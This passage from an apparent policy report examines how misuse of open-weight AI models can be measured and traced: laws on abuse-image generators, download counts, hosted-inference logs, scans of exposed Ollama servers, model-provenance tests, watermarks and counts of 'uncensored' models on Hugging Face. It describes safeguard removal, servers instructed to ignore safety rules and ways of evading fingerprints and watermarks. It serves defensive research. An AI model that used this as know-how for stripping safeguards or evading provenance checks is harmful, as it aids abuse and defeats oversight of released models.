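Intent may be hard to prove. Police might seize a computer that contains a generator but no prompts or finished images. An offender could also combine a general image-editing model with an adapter for one person's likeness, so that neither file is an abuse generator on its own. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under these laws to use as a guide.

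Testing a suspicious model is legally risky too, since a successful test may create an illegal image. Researchers have developed ways to examine an adapter's internal activity without producing images, but Mai and colleagues say these methods need more work to withstand deliberate evasion. The 2026 Act allows the government to authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce child abuse material. The government has not yet put this into practice, and the United States has no equivalent. Developers and hubs may therefore have no lawful way to test for this misuse directly.

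Existing laws on images might also apply to model files. Guidance from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, treats data that someone can convert into a photograph as equivalent to the photograph. If such data includes model weights, platforms' duties to remove illegal images could extend to some models. The comparison is weak for most models because weights do not usually store recoverable pictures. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found only 109 near copies among 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated training images.

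US federal law covers the distribution of these images but not the tools that make them. Some states restrict the tools. Texas bans developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child abuse material, and Tennessee bans tools designed for that purpose. Minnesota bars anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting users digitally undress an identifiable person, unless doing so takes substantial technical skill from the user. This rule probably fits a company that hosts an undressing model better than a developer that only published the original weights.

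### Requests that depend on seeing use

NIST and Srikumar et al. both recommend that developers set up a channel for reports, plan for incidents, cooperate with model hubs and share what they learn. Both also suggest that developers consider offering a model through an API before publishing its weights. None of this requires seeing what happens on private machines, so a small developer with no hosted service could do most of it.

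Detecting misuse automatically, collecting usage statistics and intervening directly in an agent's behaviour all require access to the system running the model. A developer that also hosts its model can do all three on its own service, but a low count of violations there is not evidence that people are using downloaded copies responsibly.

Mai and colleagues list some indirect signals about downloaded copies, such as download counts, the base model that an uploader declares and the example images on a model's page. Uploaders supply much of this information and can easily falsify it. The signals also disappear when people move a model to a private forum or a file-sharing site. Some image models add watermarks that could help investigators connect a picture to a model, but studies disagree about whether fine-tuning removes them.

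NIST does not specify how many of these signals a developer should follow. One company might open a feedback page and wait, while another searches hubs every week and asks hosts for data, and both could say they monitor for misuse. Documentation would help to tell them apart, because NIST asks developers to summarise how they monitor each distribution channel and how they determine whether the monitoring works. NIST counts the public release of weights as a channel, so a complete summary would have to cover downloaded copies as well as the developer's own service. NIST recommends sharing these summaries with other companies "as appropriate" but does not specifically ask developers to publish them.

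## Measurements of use: what the developer, the hub and the host can each see

Nobody knows how many people use a given open-weight model or what they all do with it. Hubs count downloads, inference hosts log requests, developers watch their own services and receive complaints, and security researchers scan the internet for servers that people have left open. Each method covers a different group of users.

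### Download counts and family trees

Download counts are the easiest figures to find because hubs publish them, and they roughly show which models attract attention. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, about 200 models on Hugging Face, or 0.01 percent of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads. A small safety team at a hub could therefore cover a large share of downloads by examining a few hundred models. It would still miss most derivatives, and a model built for abuse may do serious damage with only a few dozen downloads.

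Downloads are only weakly linked to use. Suppose a hospital group downloads a general-purpose model once, installs it on its own servers and gives 10,000 employees access. In the same month, a software company runs an automated test 10,000 times, and each run downloads a fresh copy of another model, checks that it loads and deletes it. A hub that counts every completed download would record one for the hospital group's model and 10,000 for the software company's, although only the hospital group's model has users. If each employee sends 20 requests a day, that single download leads to 200,000 requests a day.

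The hub could count each account only once, which would cut the software company's total to 1, but the hospital would still count as one download. The count is even less useful as a measure of harm. The hospital's count would be 1 whether none, one or all of its employees used the model to write blackmail letters.

Casper and colleagues cited 3 million monthly downloads for gpt-oss-120b. Nobody can convert that figure into a number of users either without knowing how many of the downloads were automated and how many people each copy served.

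The download count on a developer's own page also leaves out downloads made elsewhere. Someone who downloads Unsloth's copy of Muse Glimmer, for example, adds nothing to the count on Meta's page. Some developers release models outside hubs altogether. In comments to NTIA in 2024, Hugging Face noted that xAI had released its Grok model through a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another.

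Hubs also let uploaders declare which base model a derivative came from, and a developer can follow these declarations to find modified versions of its model. This works best when the uploader wants people to know the model's origin. Someone who posts an "uncensored" Llama to attract downloads has a reason to name Llama, while someone who sells a fraud tool may prefer not to. Identifying an undeclared derivative requires testing the model itself.

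### Registrations for gated downloads

Mai and colleagues note that gated downloads can give a developer a record of who obtained a model, often with contact details. For the hospital's model, that record would list only the person in the computing department who filled in the form.

Gating is more informative when the developer admits few people and checks who they are. Hugging Face describes a stricter version in which an independent organisation grants access for specific, well-justified research projects. If such a model turned up on a criminal forum, investigators would have a short list of people to question. A form that automatically approves requests for a popular model might collect hundreds of thousands of names, some of them false, and would miss anyone who got a copy elsewhere.

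### Logs of hosted inference

An inference host can record when each request arrived, which account sent it and how long it was. If the host keeps the text, it can also see what the user asked for. These logs measure use much more closely than download counts do.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. The records covered about 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and produce. Most of the paper's analysis of individual models covers November 2024 to November 2025. The team came from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

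Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models grew fastest, from as little as 1.2 percent of weekly traffic in late 2024 to almost 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens over the period, Alibaba's Qwen models 5.59 trillion and Meta's Llama models 3.96 trillion. Use of open-weight models rose when developers released major new ones and stayed high after the first weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign that customers had put the models into products.

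A developer could learn a lot about demand from these figures but almost nothing about misuse, because the researchers had no access to the text of any request or answer. They worked from metadata, such as the time of a request, the model chosen and the number of tokens. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on labels that OpenRouter had produced separately:

- OpenRouter took a random sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts and answers, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount.
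- It sent up to the first 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt to a Google service that sorts text by subject.
- The researchers discarded labels in which the service had less than 50 percent confidence and grouped the rest into categories such as programming, translation and role-play.

None of these categories separates lawful from unlawful use. A request for malware would probably count as programming, and a phishing email might count as business writing. The researchers placed adult content under role-play, but an adult-content label does not show whether the material was legal. A harmful instruction that came after a long introduction could fall outside the first 1,000 characters. The discount adds another bias, since a fraudster has a reason to pay full price and keep the prompts private.

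The study also leaves out people who buy access directly from a developer or another host, companies that run models on their own servers, and everyone with a model on a private machine. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that they miss some use outside the platform but still call OpenRouter a representative view, citing its millions of users and the more than half of its use that comes from outside the United States. A platform that large can still be unrepresentative, because OpenRouter is most useful to people who want to compare models or switch between them. A hospital that chose one model and installed it locally would have little reason to become a customer. The one-third share is therefore a weak estimate of worldwide use, though it measures OpenRouter's own traffic well.

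A host that reads its own logs could look for misuse directly, but it would make many errors. Hugging Face warned NTIA that people easily get around content filters and that false alarms can block researchers acting in good faith. It also noted that people can use cloud computing in ways that break a provider's terms but are hard to detect. A company that rents out whole machines may know who is paying but not see the requests that the customer sends to a model running on them.

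### Abuse on the developer's own service and reports from outside

Developers that also host their open-weight models can use their own logs to make informed guesses about how people use downloaded copies. If customers of DeepSeek's API repeatedly ask for help with a new kind of investment scam, people with local copies are probably trying it too. Tse and colleagues suggest a similar inference from closed models to open ones.

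This method is good for discovering kinds of misuse but poor for estimating how common they are. A criminal who expects the developer to read requests and close accounts has a strong incentive to move to a private copy. A drop in abuse on the hosted service could mean that fewer people are misusing the model, or that the same people have moved to private copies.

Few public figures on misuse exist, even for hosted services. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that developers report child sexual abuse material that users generate or upload, but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Outsiders therefore have no reliable rate of fraud or harassment on hosted services to compare with evidence about open-weight models.

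User reports can inform the developer about use it has no logs of, but they have to pass through other people and organizations first. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya's 2025 progress report for Partnership on AI, describes the usual route. A user notices a problem and tells the company behind the app, which verifies the report and passes it to the model's developer. The report can get lost at each step. A hospital employee who receives a dangerous answer may know only the name of the hospital's chat assistant, and the hospital may not know who to contact at the developer.

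Developers can also offer bug bounties, which pay people who find and report specific faults. A bounty hunter might show that a certain prompt defeats a model's refusals in nine attempts out of ten. The developer would then know about a weakness but not whether anyone had exploited it. Partnership on AI's 2026 review also found that developers collect feedback on security risks more readily than on broader safety concerns, so a victim of harassment may find it harder to report a problem than someone who has found a security flaw.

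### Scans for exposed servers

Internet scans are the only one of these methods that reaches computers people run themselves, and they find only those that the owner has exposed, by mistake or by choice. For example, Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from its own machine by default. Changing one setting can make it accept requests from the whole internet, and a scanner can then find it.

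*Silent Brothers* describes a search for such machines by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different Ollama servers in 130 countries. In its report on the results, The Hacker News (2026) put China's share at a little over 30 percent, the largest of any country.

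The total overstates how many servers were reliably available, since 36 percent of them appeared only once in the whole period. About 23,000 servers, or 13 percent, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76 percent of the observations. Those 23,000 are a better starting point for using the scan to estimate how much computing power strangers could borrow.

The servers disclosed which models they had and how their owners had set them up. More than 48 percent advertised support for tools, which let a model run code or operate other software. The researchers also found 201 servers, about 0.1 percent of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS treats this count as a minimum because it could read only the instructions that servers revealed. Owners may write such instructions for fiction, research or crime, so the count does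 not measure how many owners intended misuse.

The scan did not measure how many people used each server or what they asked for. It also missed every Ollama installation with the default setting, every server behind a working firewall and everyone who used different software. The sample therefore leans towards owners who were careless or meant to share their servers. A competent criminal would probably not leave a server open, since strangers could use it for free and investigators could find it.

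Criminals might instead use other people's exposed servers. SentinelLABS warns that an attacker could produce spam or phishing messages on a stranger's machine while the owner pays for the electricity. Some of these machines are on home internet connections, so malicious traffic sent through them may appear to come from an ordinary household. The owner is technically the host and could keep logs, but probably does not know about the misuse. Investigators would also struggle to reach many owners. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16 to 19 percent of the servers, depending on the method.

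The scan and the OpenRouter study give quite different pictures of which models are popular:

| | OpenRouter study | SentinelLABS and Censys scan |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tokens processed | Servers and observations of them |
| Leading open-weight families | DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama | Llama, Qwen2, Gemma2 |
| Evidence about purpose | Subject labels for a small sample | Settings and visible instructions |
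| Main groups left out | Direct customers of developers and other hosts; self-run models | Private or protected servers; other software; hosted services |

Hardware probably explains part of the difference. The most common models on the exposed servers had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72 percent of the compressed formats that SentinelLABS recorded stored each weight in 4 bits. People were choosing models that fit on modest machines, while OpenRouter's customers could use much larger ones without buying equipment. Some of DeepSeek's smaller models are built on Llama and Qwen, so the scan may have counted them under those names. Google ranked tenth among open-weight developers on OpenRouter, so a developer that looked only at OpenRouter would underestimate how widely people run Google's Gemma models at home.

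Developers could use a scan to decide whom to warn. Nearly half of the servers had models in the same 4-bit format, and the three leading model families ranked in the same order however SentinelLABS counted. If someone discovered a flaw in a popular compressed model, its developer would know that the flaw affected thousands of machines, even though it could not contact their owners.

### What developers collect and share

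NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) examines the wider problem. The agency held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. The report documents difficulties but does not prescribe solutions.

One of the main difficulties is that companies don't share information with each other. Rao and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless a company that deploys them monitors use and shares what it finds. Workshop participants asked what they should report to companies above and below them in the supply chain, and where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Some observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news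 coverage, which would leave out misuse that no journalist heard about.

NIST's report covers the monitoring of individual AI systems and their immediate surroundings but expressly leaves out measurements of how models spread, a gap that matters for open-weight models. The report is therefore more useful to a hospital that runs a model than to a developer trying to find out whether the hospital has it.

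Pratt and Tanjaya examined what 12 organisations were doing in November 2024. Seven had open models, including Meta, Mistral and Microsoft, and five had restricted ones, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They rated adoption of a practice "low" if one to three organisations had adopted it or some had partially adopted it, "medium" if four to six had adopted it, and "high" if seven or more had.

| Practice | Adoption |
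|---|---|
| Describing a channel for feedback | High |
| Monitoring for incidents and policy violations | Medium |
| Summarising users' feedback | Medium |
| Publishing aggregate usage statistics | Low |
| Sharing information on applications built with the model | Low |
| Sharing summaries of incidents and violations | Low |
| Explaining how the developer follows up feedback | Low |
| Giving people incentives to send feedback | Low |
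| Building tools to share activity logs with trusted outsiders | None |
| Tracking watermarks or other identifiers | None |
| Systematically reporting incidents to a third party | None |

Developers were better at collecting information than at sharing it. Pratt and Tanjaya found clear progress only where companies had a business reason to act, such as wanting feedback for training. They did not judge how well any organisation carried out a practice, so a "high" rating for feedback channels could include an email address that nobody checks. The table also combines open and restricted models. For open models, they found little evidence that anyone tracked and shared usage, and they concluded that developers could not feasibly monitor usage logs with current technology.

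More recent evidence is mixed. Partnership on AI's 2026 review covered 13 organisations and found that the leading ones had made significant progress in sharing usage information. Pratt and Tanjaya also wrote this review, drawing on more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average company's score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, with post-deployment use and impact among the areas where companies disclosed least. Both findings can be true, since a few companies can improve while the average falls. The index also added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and indicators on usage data and monitoring, so part of the drop may come from a harder test and a different group of companies.

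Neither result suggests much improvement for open-weight models. Partnership on AI's 2026 review concluded that guidance on reporting the impact of open models is hard to put into practice and that this reduces reporting.

### The privacy case against collecting more

A developer could try to close these gaps by adding software to its releases that sends usage data back, but this would undermine one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model. The hospital in the earlier example may have installed its own copy so that patients' records would never leave the building. Hugging Face told NTIA that local hosting resolves such concerns, and that the main privacy risks in using these models come from API services that store what users type. Hugging Face benefits commercially when people download models, but the argument holds regardless.

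Reporting software would also be a poor way to catch offenders, because they would be the most likely to remove it. The developer would end up with detailed records of honest users and few records of anyone else.

Removing names from the data does not fully protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help an outsider identify the person using it. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, which the OpenRouter study illustrates. OpenRouter asked for consent, withheld the text and released only broad categories, which protected its customers but made the results almost useless for finding misuse.

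The law can prevent a company from sharing logs even when it wants to. Pratt and Tanjaya explain that logs may contain personal data that a host cannot legally pass on without consent, and that contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. They suggest statistical methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person, but say it is unclear how to apply these methods to data about AI use. They also note that a draft of the EU's code of practice left open how to monitor open models without harming downstream users.

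These objections apply much more strongly to surveillance of private machines than to better reporting by hosts. A company that sells access to open-weight models already handles every request, and many such companies could check for abuse without sending any text to the developer. Partnership on AI's 2026 review goes further, saying that developers with their own hosted services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. That is probably too confident, given the trade-off that Rao and colleagues describe, but the claim is reasonable for simple totals.

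For each open-weight model, a host could publish how many requests it served, how many it checked for abuse, how many accounts it closed and the broad reasons for closing them. The number of requests checked is essential, because 50 closed accounts could result from a thorough search that found little or a brief one that found a lot. The developer could compare the figures across hosts and look into a sudden rise in one kind of abuse, without anyone having to hand over a customer's prompts.

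## Experiments on tracing a model back to its source

Uploaders often do not say which base model they started from. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a model's ancestry, reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. It also cites an earlier finding that more than 60 percent of models on the site had no documented parent.

The main techniques for tracing an undeclared derivative differ in what the tester needs and in whether the developer had to prepare for them.

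| Technique | What the tester needs | Preparation before release |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The files of both models | None |
| Comparing answers | A way to send prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and some unrelated models | None |
| Planted fingerprint | A way to send prompts to the suspect model, plus a secret query and its answer | The developer trains the answer into the model |
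| Watermark | Text or images from the model, plus a secret key | The developer builds the signal into the weights |

### Comparing weights

Developers set a model's weights to random numbers before training it. Training changes the numbers, but two models that started from the same ones remain recognisably alike. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this resemblance to test the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random numbers. The test's p-value is the probability of a resemblance at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true.

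Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The order of the rows is an accident of the random start. The test takes the same layer from both models and pairs up their rows so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If the models share an ancestor, row 1 usually pairs with row 1 and row 2 with row 2. If they are unrelated, the pairing looks like a shuffled deck. A rank correlation measures the difference:

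r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of rows, and dᵢ is the distance between the position of row i and the position of its partner. r is close to 1 if the rows stayed in the same positions and close to 0 if their order is random. Zhu and colleagues convert r into a p-value for each layer and then combine the layers.

The researchers tried the test on 21 models that share the design of the 7-billion-parameter Llama. These models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the test identified all 69. In the listed results for Llama 2, every related model had a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent, while the unrelated models had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model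 from Mistral, came from Llama 2.

The exact p-values require both models to have the same design. Zhu and colleagues built a second version of the test that works across designs and tolerates some deliberate disguise, but its p-values are only approximate. They used it to identify which layers Meta had reused from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in a smaller model. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, to see whether close similarity would cause a false positive. The second version's lowest p-value for this pair was 0.027, which a conventional 5 percent cut-off would have flagged, but it was far above the values for related models.

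Other weight tests have continued to work after the changes that people commonly make to published models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that its score distinguished a model's descendants from models that other developers had trained independently. The descendants had been fine-tuned, pruned (stripped of weights that contribute little), quantized or merged with a LoRA. The score did not link models related only by distillation, and Zhu and colleagues likewise count a distilled model as independent. If Meta started Muse Glimmer from fresh random numbers, a weight test would not connect it to Muse Spark, even though Meta trained it on Muse Spark's outputs.

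Some of this work has become usable software. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes the Model Provenance Kit, which compares the designs, vocabularies and weights of two models to check whether they are related. According to Clubic's *Cisco dévoile un « test ADN » pour modèles d'IA*, the kit runs on an ordinary processor and was right on 96.4 percent of 111 test pairs. The four related pairs it missed all involved drastic changes, such as cutting a model from 12 layers to 4. Cisco left vocabulary similarity out of the final score because unrelated developers often use the same vocabulary.

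### Telling parent from child

A close match between two sets of weights shows that they are related but not which came first. If a start-up fine-tunes Llama and then finds a similar model on a hub, that model might be a copy of the start-up's work or another descendant of Llama.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, use a third model from the same family to work out the direction. Suppose that A and B are parent and child in an unknown order, and W is the third model, which they call the witness. Treating each model as a point in space, they measure the angle at A between the line to B and the line to W:

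overlap at A = (B − A)·(W − A) / (‖B − A‖ ‖W − A‖)

They then repeat the calculation at B. People fine-tune a parent for different purposes, so the lines from a parent to its children point in nearly unrelated directions and the overlap is low. From a child, the lines to the parent and to a sibling both involve undoing the child's own training, so they point in similar directions. If two children's changes are equally large and unrelated, the overlap is 0 at the parent and about 0.71 at the child. The model with the lower overlap is therefore probably the parent.

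This rule was right in 95.3 percent of parent-child decisions among 176 language models, and the results held up when Li and colleagues added noise to the weights or pruned them. The better of their two scores identified the original model in all 16 language-model families. It did so in four of the five image-generator families, but five families are too few to establish a reliable rate. Li and colleagues treated the relationships that uploaders declared on Hugging Face as the true ones, so any false declarations would have affected the results.

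### Comparing answers

When a company offers a suspect model only through an app or an API, outsiders cannot inspect the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the ability to send prompts.

The tester sends the same T random prompts to the suspect model g and the possible parent f, and records the first token of each answer. The prompts are short fragments without an obvious next word, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" the same way. The match rate is the share of prompts on which the two models agree:

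μ = (number of prompts where f and g give the same token) / T

Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models that are clearly not its ancestors. A z-test then checks whether μ is higher than each control's rate μᵢ by more than chance would explain:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

In this formula, p is the average of the two rates. If a suspect agreed with the possible parent on 40 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30 percent, z would be about 8, which is very strong evidence. Each control adds another chance of a statistical false alarm, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the threshold to keep the overall risk at 5 percent. They declare a match only if the possible parent beats every control.

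They tested the method on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, it found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of its matches were correct. Choosing the prompts more carefully gave similar results with only 500 per model. Li and colleagues later ran the test on their own collection of models, where it found 146 of 160 derivatives and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons between unrelated models.

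The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four random controls on their more varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of the declared matches were correct. Two medical models may give similar answers because both learned from medical texts, and a tester who compares them only with general-purpose controls can mistake the resemblance for ancestry. Adding prompts slightly lowered the share of correct matches, because the test then detected weaker resemblances, including some between models that different teams built independently.

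Nikolić and colleagues mainly studied people who were not trying to hide a model's origin. *Stemma* (2026), a more recent test for models behind an API, also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to avoid detection. This assumption is reasonable for a company that forgot to credit its base model, but much less so for someone who sells a fraud tool. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the fraud tool wasn't built on the base model being tested for.

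### Planted fingerprints

To make a model easier to identify later, a developer can train it before release to give a particular answer to a secret query that no ordinary user would type. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it probably descends from the developer's model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced an early version of this method for chatbots and reported that the trained answer survived extensive fine-tuning.

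With n secret queries xᵢ and planned answers yᵢ, the tester calculates a success rate:

S = (number of queries where g(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

A few queries can provide strong evidence of a model's source. If an unrelated model had a 1 percent chance of giving each of five planned answers, independently of the others, it would give all five about once in 10 billion attempts. Real answers may not be independent, so testers also need to try the queries on unrelated models.

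*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, explains that further training has long been the main test of a fingerprint's durability because it is so common. Researchers also test whether fingerprints survive quantization, pruning and merging. Merging is a difficult test because it mixes the fingerprinted weights with weights that never had the fingerprint.

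*FPEdit* (2025) compares several fingerprints on four models, compressing the models to 8 and 4 bits per weight and pruning 5 to 20 percent of their weights. It also tests merging a fingerprinted Llama 2 with its chat version in different proportions. UTF, an older method, kept a 100 percent success rate at every proportion, probably because it attaches the fingerprint to rare tokens that the other model hardly uses. The paper presents its own method, also called FPEdit, as a better balance between durability, stealth and the model's general ability. This method edits a small set of weights, and it raised no false alarms on any model tested.

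Fingerprints suit a hub or developer that wants to check a suspicious chatbot through its public interface. They cannot help with models already in circulation, since the developer has to plant the fingerprint before release. Proving a match in public may also mean revealing the secret query, and a developer with only one query could not rely on it again. The survey also lists training methods designed to erase fingerprints.

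### Watermarks in text and images

Investigators often have only a model's output, such as a batch of scam emails. A watermark puts a statistical signal in that output, so investigators can check for it without access to the model.

In a common scheme for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the division changes from word to word. The model slightly favours green tokens. Ordinary text contains a predictable share of them, γ, so a tester with the key counts the green tokens G in a passage of T tokens and calculates:

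z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose half of all tokens are green and a 200-token passage contains 130 of them. The passage would score about 4.2, which fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would reach. A 50-token message with the same share of green tokens would score only 2.1, and about one in 60 unmarked messages would score at least that high. Short phishing emails are therefore hard to trace unless investigators can link several of them.

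A developer can train an image generator to hide a string of bits in every picture. A detector reads the bits and counts how many agree with the developer's string. An unmarked picture should match about half the bits. If the string has 48 bits, the chance that an unmarked picture matches at least 41 is about 1 in 3 million.

Most text watermarks rely on software that adjusts the choice of words as the model writes. This works on a company's own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can run them without the software. Open-weight developers therefore have to train the watermark into the weights, and it has to survive any changes users make to those weights.

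*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested text watermarks of this kind under quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite it as evidence that these common changes can make current watermarks undetectable. Later designs look more promising. *MarkTune* (2025) rewards a model during training for producing a detectable signal and penalises it for writing worse. The resulting watermarks were almost as detectable as those added while a model generates text, and they reportedly survived rewording and changes to the weights.

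*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed specifically to survive merging. Its experiments used three merging methods, several fine-tuned models and repeated rounds of merging. Merging the watermarked model with its unmarked original approximated the worst case well, so developers can use it as an easy test before release. Both results come from inventors testing their own methods, and Casper and colleagues point out that the field lacks a standard test for realistic combinations of changes, such as compression followed by more training.

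### False alarms across a whole hub

A small error rate can cause many mistakes on a large hub. Suppose a hub has 2 million models, 5,000 of which descend from a particular base model. A test detects 90 percent of true derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other models. Testing the whole hub would correctly flag 4,500 models and wrongly flag about 2,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
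|---|---|---|---|
| True derivatives | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Other models | about 2,000 | about 1,993,000 | 1,995,000 |

The test flags about 6,500 models, and about 69 percent of them are true derivatives. If the hub automatically deleted every flagged model, nearly a third of the deletions would affect people who had never used the base model, and 500 true derivatives would stay online. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as a worse failure than a missed derivative.

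The experiments are too small to show that a test makes fewer mistakes than this. The rerun by Li and colleagues produced one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons, or 0.04 percent. With that rate and their detection rate of 91 percent, about 85 percent of the hub's flags would be right. But because the rate is based on a single false alarm, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.23 percent, in which case only about half the flags would be right. A tester would have to check about 3,000 unrelated models without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.1 percent, and Cisco's benchmark had 111 pairs in total.

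A hub has an advantage over outside investigators because it already holds the files. For models of the same design, it could use the exact version of the test by Zhu and colleagues and require a p-value below one in a billion. If the test's assumptions hold, chance alone should then produce almost no false alarms across 2 million models. Comparing weights would therefore be a much better basis for action than comparing answers.

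The hub could also test only the models whose pages have suspicious descriptions or complaints. If it picked out 20,000 models this way and 2,500 were true derivatives, the original error rates would give 2,250 correct flags and about 18 wrong ones, so more than 99 percent of the flags would be right.

Automatically taking down every model that matches Llama would still be a bad idea, because a model can be built on Llama without breaking a hub's rules. Meditron, a medical model, would correctly match Llama, and so would a model built to write scams. A hub could reasonably use matches to decide which models a person should examine first, then look for evidence that a model breaks its rules.

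### From ancestry to enforcement

A successful test can show that two models share weights, or that a text probably came from a marked model. *Training Leaves Traces* warns that its score is not a legal determination and does not establish ownership. A company may also reuse another's weights openly. Cisco (2026) notes that public documentation names Alibaba's Qwen as the base of some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models.

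None of these techniques identifies the person who used a model or what they wanted from it. Everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file, with the same fingerprint and watermark. A developer could put a different mark in each copy it gives to vetted testers, and might then be able to trace a leak to one of them. This method would be of little use after a public release.

Another kind of forensic work on model weights has similar limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models…*, the research group UnemploymentLabs inferred the type of chip behind several Chinese models from patterns left by the models' random starting numbers. The group cautioned that this did not show where the chips were, how the developers got access to them, or whether anyone had broken export rules.

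Hubs would also have to run these tests routinely. Casper and colleagues say that mapping the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, while thousands of new models may arrive each day. Tracing merged models, which have several parents, has been another gap, although *modelDNA* reports recovering each parent's share of some merges from small samples of their weights. A smaller system could compare each new upload with a short list of popular or dangerous models. Cisco's kit already works roughly this way, with a reference set of 150 models.

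The UK AI Security Institute compares provenance methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations because both can be useful even though people can evade them with some effort. It expects the main barrier to adoption to be building the methods into the platforms that distribute models. No hub or developer appears to have announced that it uses any of these techniques to enforce its rules. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, or in those for several image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes. Some developers may use the methods without saying so, but a hub can't check for a secret fingerprint without knowing which query to send.

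## Counts of harmful derivatives on model hubs

Many uploaders use words like "uncensored" to label models whose safeguards have been removed, so researchers can count these models by searching hubs for those words, without testing the weights. This method misses derivatives with neutral names or empty model pages, and it includes some models that still have their safeguards.

### Safety-stripped language models

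10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes the most detailed of these searches. The company, which works on AI security, looked for 55 terms on Hugging Face, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and produced 17,727 repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face stores models and datasets. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them:

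| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safety-stripped models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Harmful datasets | 178 |
| False search results | 5,367 |

The figure of 3,471 is an estimate with an unknown margin of error, because GPT-5 labeled the search results in a single pass and nobody checked its labels or estimated how many were wrong. GPT-5 rejected 30 percent of the results, so the search terms alone are unreliable.

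People had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the copies. The originals were spread across accounts much more widely, and 61 percent of the accounts that posted originals had posted only one.

An earlier count in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 Hugging Face accounts by 9 September 2025. The search terms included "uncensored", "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed". A role-play model may just be good at staying in character, so the total probably includes models that still refuse harmful requests.

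Sokhansanj also tested whether these models behave as advertised by giving 20 of them 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. On average, they complied fully or partly with 80.0 percent of the requests, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models. GPT-5 judged the answers and agreed with a human about compliance in 99.7 percent of a sample of 300. This is good evidence that removing safeguards works, but it doesn't show how many of the 8,608 models lack them, because the selection favoured large, recent models that already appeared to be modified.

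The same study found that five accounts served 60.6 percent of the recorded downloads. Its abstract attributes this share to the top 5 percent of accounts, which would be about 65, and 10a Labs repeats the percentage as a share of models. Five accounts is probably correct, since the top 20 served 85.8 percent.

Sokhansanj saw growth slow in mid-2025 and suggested this was because developers were releasing fewer notable base models. But according to 10a Labs, uploads of originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 a month after November 2025, when a new program made removing safeguards much easier.

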